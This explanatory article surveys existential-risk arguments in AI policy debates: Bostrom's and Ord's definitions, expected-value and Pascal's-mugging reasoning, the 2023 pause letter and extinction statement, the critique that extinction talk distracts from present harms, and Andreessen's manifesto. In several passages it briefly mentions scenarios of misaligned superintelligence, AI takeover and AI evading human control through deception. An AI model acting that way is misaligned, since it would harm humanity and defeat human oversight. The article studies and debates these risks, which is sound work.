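# Existential-risk arguments in the debate over AI regulation and technological progress

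## What an existential-risk argument claims, and who makes one about AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since 2023, such risks have played a large part in the dispute over how far governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates of caution, who want AI development slowed, restricted or stopped, warn that people could lose control of AI or use it for mass killing. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little or no restriction, respond by warning of stagnation, deaths that faster progress would have prevented, world government, and defeat by a rival state. Both sides argue that some disaster would be final, so even a modest chance of it should weigh heavily on policy.

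### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent as well as large, so a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, falls outside the definition however horrible it would be, because humanity could eventually recover.

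In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into three kinds. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

Opponents of regulation can use the concept of existential risk because it covers dystopia as well as extinction. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans at almost every intellectual task, which is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. It also includes a "misguided world government" that uses surveillance to stop technological progress permanently. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) includes extinction and permanent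 stagnation among its four classes of existential risk. Writers on AI safety have kept the concept this broad. *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives human extinction and "permanent global totalitarianism" as its two examples.

The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* called technological stagnation a "real dystopian danger", using the idea much as Bostrom had framed it. Many advocates of caution would not object. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the same episode, reports that people worried about existential risk regularly affirm that never building advanced AI would be tragic, but doubt that this will happen. In 2002, Bostrom thought a permanent halt to progress much less probable than sudden extinction and advised against giving it a dominant place, though he thought a substantial slowdown would call for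 a closer look. He gave more weight to lasting bad regimes. He also asked, but did not settle, whether a delay that outlasted everyone now alive would itself count as a catastrophe.

The scope of the definition is also open to dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. If a world regime could fall but almost certainly never will, humanity's potential survives on one reading, but most of the expected value is lost. Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe under either definition, but whether stagnation or tyranny counts can depend on which definition a speaker has in mind.

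### A small chance of an enormous loss

Much of the power of these arguments comes from expected-value reasoning, which multiplies how bad each outcome would be by how probable it is, then compares the products. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives about a century, that makes ten million billion future lives. A policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, then saves a hundred million lives in expectation. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today are counted, the same policy saves eighty. At probabilities this small, the argument depends almost entirely on counting people who do not yet exist equally with those who do, a moral premise that many reject.

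Economists can get a similar result while discounting the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the probability that AI ends in disaster, models how much consumption a benevolent planner would have society give up to remove an extinction risk. For one set of small risks, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. Even with a growing risk capped at 0.000001, the planner would give up a substantial share, particularly where AI speeds up growth the most. In this model, optimism about AI's economic effects is a reason to spend more on safety, because there is more to lose.

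The standard objection is that such products can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him, by magic, with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that the multiplication favors handing over his wallet, so he does. Anyone can exploit this reasoning by naming a reward large enough to outweigh the listener's doubt. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) see the same flaw in the AI debate, where giving extinction an unfathomably large negative value makes avoiding it everyone's top priority all the time.

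Advocates of caution know the problem well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed of them, coined the name "Pascal's mugging", according to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026). Before the product of a probability and an impact sways anyone, that paper requires a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact and, "crucially", a search for other hypotheses whose products are as large or larger. In the AI dispute, the obvious candidates are stagnation and global tyranny. If these would also be permanent, there are enormous possible losses on both sides, and which policy is better has to depend on the probabilities, because the size of the stakes can no longer settle it.

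A common reply is that the label "Pascal's mugging" does not fit AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term says people apply it to any case with high stakes, when it belongs only to cases where the probability is also tiny. The entry likens work on AI safety to voting, where a small chance of making a difference is ordinarily reason enough to act. Ord's estimates are not tiny. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse 2020), an interview, reports them as 1 in 6 for all existential risks over the next hundred years and 1 in 10 for AI. At such probabilities, the argument does not depend on counting future generations. Even a 1 percent chance that everyone now alive will die amounts to eighty million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, but they dispute the 1 percent estimate.

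It is also hard to find a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years, then one with a slightly lower probability of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket promises an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its holder dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it recommends giving up a sure good, however great, for a tiny chance of something vast; it lets a tiny increase in risk outweigh any gain, however large; or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better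 than C. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that the theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people may then set it aside, as humans have done for most of their history. That is a reasonable way to refuse the mugger, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to decide about a risk of 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

Some supporters of regulation appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which holds that when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, society should not wait for proof before guarding against it. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the example of a cave that is unsafe for a person who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if it turns out to be empty. A column in Prospect recounts that Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote the accelerationists' best-known manifesto, put the principle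 on a list of hostile ideas. Libertarians such as Adam Thierer prefer "permissionless innovation", which *Radical Optionality* describes as government enforcing existing law and encouraging voluntary standards. Others want evidence of harm first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill on the ground that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Narayanan and Kapoor grant that evidence of an irreversible disaster may arrive too late. But restriction may also do irreversible harm, and then the precautionary principle gives a reason against both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted.

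### The camps

Besides the camps that favor caution and acceleration, there is a third, the present-harms critics, who hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI already does, such as surveillance, biased decisions and the exploitation of workers. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto-like text from each camp: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organization concerned with extinction from AI; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which represents the critics. They examined each text's picture of the future, its view of the present social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

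The texts disagree on almost every substantive point. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers didn't intend, to wipe out humanity, and wants an international "off switch" for its development. Andreessen expects abundance and treats regulators and skeptics as obstacles to it. DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to shape it, and only DAIR treats refusing to build as a legitimate choice in its own right. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev found what they call "critical juncture logic" in all of the texts. Each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own radical remedy, whether that is global control, free markets or grassroots mobilization. They argue that this crowds out more modest policies that governments could revise as they learn.

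Three texts are a small sample, which Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge by calling their study a snapshot. Their word for the shared pattern, "deterministic", also seems too strong. A warning that something will happen unless people act is a conditional forecast, and most political appeals have that form. The word fits DAIR worst, since DAIR openly rejects the idea that AI's course is inevitable. But the pattern is real enough, and it explains why compromise is difficult, because people who believe that everything depends on one decision see little value in partial measures.

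The public argument is also hard to follow because it has three camps. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, pointed out that two of the camps side against the third on almost every issue. Advocates of caution and present-harms critics agree that AI is dangerous and that accelerationists play this down. The critics and the accelerationists agree that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about now. Accelerationists and advocates of caution both expect AI to advance very quickly, which the critics tend to doubt. In the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued the "no" side together for different reasons. LeCun expected AI to bring great benefits and regarded its dangers as engineering problems, while Mitchell thought the important risks were immediate ones such as disinformation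 and lost jobs.

Plenty of people fit none of the three. Readers of the LessWrong post objected that it left out the heads of the leading AI companies, who say that AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is an ordinary technology, important in the way earlier general-purpose technologies were. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend making society better able to absorb shocks and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answers a writer who shares their view of AI's economic effects so far but thinks the cyber and biological risks justify restricting what companies may release. Some people, prominently the investor Peter Thiel, fear both AI and the world government that might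 be needed to control it. Bostrom's 2002 list covers both dangers.

### Five questions to put to any such argument

Since arguments for opposite policies share one form, the form cannot show which of them is sound. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. What exactly is the catastrophe?
2. By what steps would it come about?
3. How likely is it, and on what evidence?
4. Is it irreversible?
5. Would the proposed policy lower the risk, or move it somewhere else?

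People often compare probabilities of catastrophe before they have agreed on what counts as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. The cosmologist Martin Rees once put the chance of a collapse this century at 1 in 2, but as Ord explained to Lofthouse, that estimate included collapses from which civilization might recover, while Ord's 1 in 6 did not.

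Spelling out an argument's steps shows where it could fail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does this for a skeptical argument, which holds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, that there are already good reasons to work on such frailty, and that there is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. The last step is the doubtful one, as the paper suggests. If the remedies for human frailty work slowly or only in part, takeover could still deserve separate attention.

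Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for estimating the likelihood of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate large asteroid strikes from thousands of small ones because the physics connects them. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or theory, so forecasters are left with personal judgment. A forecaster's track record can't validate that judgment either. A forecaster might know the true probability of every event but never give a figure below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster.

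Bostrom would reply that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If an analysis finds a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis is wrong may well be larger, and may account for most of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reasonable, but say it makes every estimate a guess, since no one can use a model to calculate the odds that the model itself is wrong. Ord defends publishing the guesses because other people can then try to refute them. That is a good reason for researchers to state their estimates, but a weaker one for a government to restrict people's freedom based on them.

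Advocates on each side most readily challenge the other by asking whether a policy removes a danger or only moves it elsewhere. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* objects that enforcing strict limits on AI would give governments "extraordinary authority over information and private enterprise". Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. They also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens their own claim, since it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it well enough to justify them.

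## The 2023 open letters and the charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms

*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) reports that for decades only "a handful of bloggers, academics, and autodidacts" took seriously the idea that AI might destroy humanity. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two short public texts helped make the idea respectable. They also provoked the best-known version of the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

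### A request for six months

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. Ordinary AI research and existing products could continue.

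Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. The total later passed 31,000. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The text leaked early, and pranksters or opponents added false names before FLI tightened its checks.

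Much of the letter's force comes from using the companies' own words against them. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and FLI replied, "That point is now." Four rhetorical questions earlier in the letter increase in severity, from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might replace people and the "loss of control of our civilization". A reader who worries about the first two may come to worry about the others. But the letter doesn't explain how a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4 would lead to loss of control, and instead cites a dozen books and papers in a footnote.

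The request was also vague about which models it covered. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). FLI answered in its FAQ that a limit could apply to training computation, which most researchers accepted as a rough measure of a model's power. That would make the pause measurable, but it leaves open who would measure it and what would happen to a company that refused.

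The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison gives more reason to hope for restraint from researchers than from companies competing for a market. The six months passed without a pause, and FLI marked the date by publishing *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

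### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement relied mainly on the standing of its signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and professors from Chinese universities. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

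CAIS explains the statement's brevity in its preamble, which says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. A researcher who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of eminent names makes it easier to speak up. The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagree about all four could sign it. This also limits its value as evidence, because a long list of experts shows that the worry isn't confined to cranks but not how likely any of them think extinction is, which expert surveys at least ask directly.

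The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war places it among dangers for which governments already have treaties, inspectors and emergency plans. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, added in the press release that the public hardly thought about pandemics before COVID-19. The comparison works as a claim about priority, because extinction would be at least as bad as a pandemic, but it has little support as a claim about probability. People know how viruses and warheads kill and have seen both do it, whereas extinction by AI depends on a chain of events that the statement doesn't describe.

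### How company heads could sign and keep building

Since the statement contained no specific demands, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it without changing their plans. Two of their companies had also publicly explained why they were building a technology they thought might be catastrophic.

Eight days before the statement appeared, Altman and two colleagues gave OpenAI's reasons in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected superintelligence to bring astonishing growth and a better quality of life. They also thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop, because costs were falling and more developers were joining in every year. Stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a scientific reason. Some dangers may appear only in models near human level, and some safety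 methods work only on large models, so researchers who don't work with frontier models can't study what matters most. Anthropic admitted that this creates a "difficult trade-off", since safety research might bring dangerous systems sooner.

Both defenses depend on the assumption that others will build the technology anyway. If that is true, a careful company that withdraws leaves development to careless ones. But every company that joins the race for this reason makes the assumption truer for the rest. FLI thought the labs would like to pause but were held back by competitive pressure, which a joint commitment would relieve. So the pause letter differed from the companies' position less on the danger than on whether anyone could get all the developers to stop together, which nobody tested in 2023. Amodei argued in 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, a view covered in a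 later section.

OpenAI's post also shows what a company could gain from treating the danger as a future one. OpenAI proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict superintelligence projects. It wanted no such regulation, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", for models below a high capability threshold. It said the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies.

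### What governments did next

Legislators had become interested in AI as soon as ChatGPT appeared, so it is hard to say how much the two texts contributed to what followed. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines a class of powerful models partly by whether they could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could evade human control through deception. It also sets out policy against discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, and against AI that subjects workers to undue surveillance. A summary by The Conference Board, a business research group, also lists provisions for developers to share safety information about their models with the government.

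Two days later, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It never mentions extinction, and it affirms the urgency of dealing with bias, privacy and fairness. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the practical results: a new AI Safety Institute in Britain, a scientific report that Bengio would lead, and an agreement by companies to support independent testing of their next models. The backers of the testing plan named in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) do not include China, but they do include xAI, the new company of Musk, who had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier.

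None of this stopped anyone from training a larger model. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, after complaints that it stifled innovation. The revocation ended the order's provisions on civil rights and workers as well as those on dangerous models. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that brings back some similar tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the new order as voluntary and mainly concerned with cybersecurity, and says it asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before passing them to other trusted partners.

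### The charge of distraction

The pause letter's first footnote begins by citing "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Nine days after the date on the letter, four of the paper's authors criticized it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

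They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention to imagined risks and away from what companies are doing now: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, producing huge amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They said longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, made this neglect look principled. They also objected to describing AI as an agent with a mind, because they held the people who build and deploy it responsible for its harms. Instead of a pause, they wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and workers traumatized by filtering a model's outputs.

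Their complaint that the letter addresses "none of the ongoing harms" goes too far, since FLI raised propaganda and lost jobs and asked for liability. But the letter didn't mention exploited workers or the artists whose work companies had used without paying. FLI replied in its FAQ that it cared about present harms too and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". CAIS made the same point in its press release.

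That reply answers an accusation of indifference, but the stronger accusation is that attention is limited and talk of extinction uses it up, whatever the speaker intends. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". As the philosophical reply *Big bang, low bar* recounts, an editorial in the journal Nature similarly called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and asked for action on "actual risks".

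After the CAIS statement, critics focused more on who benefits from warnings of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate labs of using research reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while facial recognition led to wrongful arrests and software underpaid workers. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, explain why a company might prefer to talk about extinction. If AI stays controllable, the company's profits are safe, and if it escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Warning of extinction therefore costs the company nothing in the near term, while rules on discrimination or data use would cost it money next year.

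Müller and Spielkamp also reject the answer that work on present and future risks is complementary. They argue that no present harm can compete with extinction in an expected-value calculation that counts all future generations. But a reader can accept either 2023 text without counting future generations.

### Does extinction talk crowd out other concerns?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the most careful reconstruction of the charge. The paper, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at FLI, divides it into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from real harm.

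Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. The success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment after 2022 more simply than warnings of doom do. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. Politicians have also addressed present harms. Biden's order covered them, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. As for the second premise, attention to one kind of danger need not reduce attention to the other. A law that makes companies test and document their models may help with both. Swoboda and colleagues concede that "some" distraction is possible, for example if a regulator must choose between cleaning biased training data and pursuing methods aimed at more advanced systems.

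Their case is weakest on the companies. They find limited evidence that companies steer discussion toward future risks, and cite Google's apology for biased images from its Gemini model as a sign of concern for present harms. But in its 2023 post, OpenAI did almost exactly what the critics describe. It asked for strict control of future systems and light treatment of current ones, and warned that applying similar standards to both would "water down" the focus on the former. That doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere or that the tactic worked. According to the New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, Altman also supported rules that would require makers of cutting-edge models to register, which would be odd if he only wanted to avoid regulation. The political examples are inconclusive too, because Newsom's bills don't show what legislators would have passed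 if nobody had talked about extinction.

Experiments can provide that comparison, at least for ordinary people. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

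The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some would look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
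| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. Only the rating of perceived impact in Study 2 fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not replicate it. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true change in Study 3 was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely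 to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a year of such headlines, since the treatment was brief and moved even beliefs about existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The rating questions also let people express concern about every risk at once. Legislators and foundations have to choose because their committee time and budgets are limited, and Hoes and Gilardi did not survey them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction talk distracts from present harms in agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

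On those questions the critics have suggestive facts but no comparable test. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to research on AI safety. They add that the foundation's fellowship program placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that the foundation had money and access. Showing diversion would require evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, or that the senators dropped a bill on discrimination to make room for one on extinction. Arnold and Toner report that the Senate forums produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI, so neither camp gained much from them.

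Arnold and Toner think the quarrel between the two camps has held regulation back. Both camps wanted AI regulated, and while they attacked each other, industry lobbyists gained ground by dismissing present and future harms alike. Both could support independent audits, public reporting of incidents, disclosure by developers and clear liability, each for its own reasons. FLI's letter and the reply by Gebru and colleagues already overlapped on several of these. The repeal of Biden's order fits this account, because it removed the protections each camp valued.

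### What the signatories ask for now

Fear of superintelligence has not displaced work on present harms at FLI, which has since moved toward both a more drastic remedy and its critics' concerns. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no time limit, until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of AI replacing people and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", language that would have fit in the critics' 2023 reply. The same month, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

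In January 2026, the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* described Bender as still more concerned with immediate risks than with threats to humanity.

However, AI-enabled cyberattacks are no longer a hypothetical danger, though an attack on a bank falls far short of extinction. Amodei wrote in 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs because little else seemed possible, and that these measures "are not enough". Amodei's main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

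## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the claim that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), responded to the warnings of spring 2023 with two texts. In both, he argues that AI will do enormous good and that the real danger is slowing it down. In the second, he calls the deaths that would result from a slowdown a form of murder. Philosophers and economists have estimated how many lives would be lost to a delay, and their answers depend heavily on whose lives they count, what they assume AI can cure, and how much safer they assume a delay would make it.

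### Andreessen's two texts

Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). In the essay, he claims that AI can "make everything we care about better" and then responds to fears about it one at a time, beginning with the fear that it will kill everyone. He argues that AI is a machine, "owned by people and controlled by people", with no evolved drive to survive and so no motive to kill. He adds that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis.

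The first point does not address the usual worry. Bostrom's superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculating device because its goal is badly specified, not because it has malice or a wish to live. The complaint about testing is stronger, but it applies equally to the prediction that AI will save the world. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this complaint when they criticize estimates of extinction risk.

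The essay also attributes support for regulation to a "moral panic" involving two groups, "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized it. The names come from Prohibition in the United States, which religious reformers supported on principle and smugglers profited from. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the Bootleggers are company heads who would gain from rules that keep out startups and open-source developers.

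Critics focused on AI's present harms had the opposite suspicion, that the same company heads talked about extinction to escape rules. Either suspicion could be right about a particular company, but neither affects whether the danger is real, just as alcohol damaged livers no matter who made money from Prohibition. Andreessen's account of self-interest also fits him. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* points out that venture capitalists like him have the most to gain if markets alone decide how people use AI.

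*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen (2023) posted on 16 October, is broader and angrier. It argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can last as a source because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. On this view, which Peter Thiel shares, stagnation is a danger in itself. The manifesto says a society that stops growing falls into infighting, "degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". Its short passage on AI claims that AI could prevent deaths from common causes, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire", so any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. It says that letting people die by blocking the AI that could have saved them "is a form of murder".

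In the next section, "The Enemy", Andreessen says that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, conducted under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Existential risk is an odd inclusion, since Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential risk. Andreessen addresses loss of control only by asserting that people "will always be the masters of technology".

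The manifesto calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and says it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. Most histories trace the principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution. Andreessen's view is close to the "proactionary principle" that the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004. More wanted decision-makers to count what people lose when a restriction blocks an innovation, and to put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Counting those losses is hard to object to, but the burden of proof is more contentious because it means going ahead whenever evidence is thin on both sides, as it is with advanced AI.

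The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, that helped to start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. According to 404 Media, people in e/acc believe that rapid development of technology, and of AI above all, is the only way to save humanity, and they call their opponents "decels". Their view of progress draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Land, another patron saint, who described markets and technology as a single self-driving process. In the manifesto's version, this "techno-capital machine" applies natural selection to ideas. The best ones spread and combine into better ones, so each advance speeds up the next, and any slowdown means losing all the advances that would have followed. But selection favors whatever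 spreads, which may not be good for people. Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us", whereas Land, in his writings of the 1990s, welcomed the prospect that it would leave humans behind.

### From slower AI to more deaths

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argues that AI will save lives, that regulation will delay AI, and that regulation will therefore kill people. It doesn't supply the evidence each step needs.

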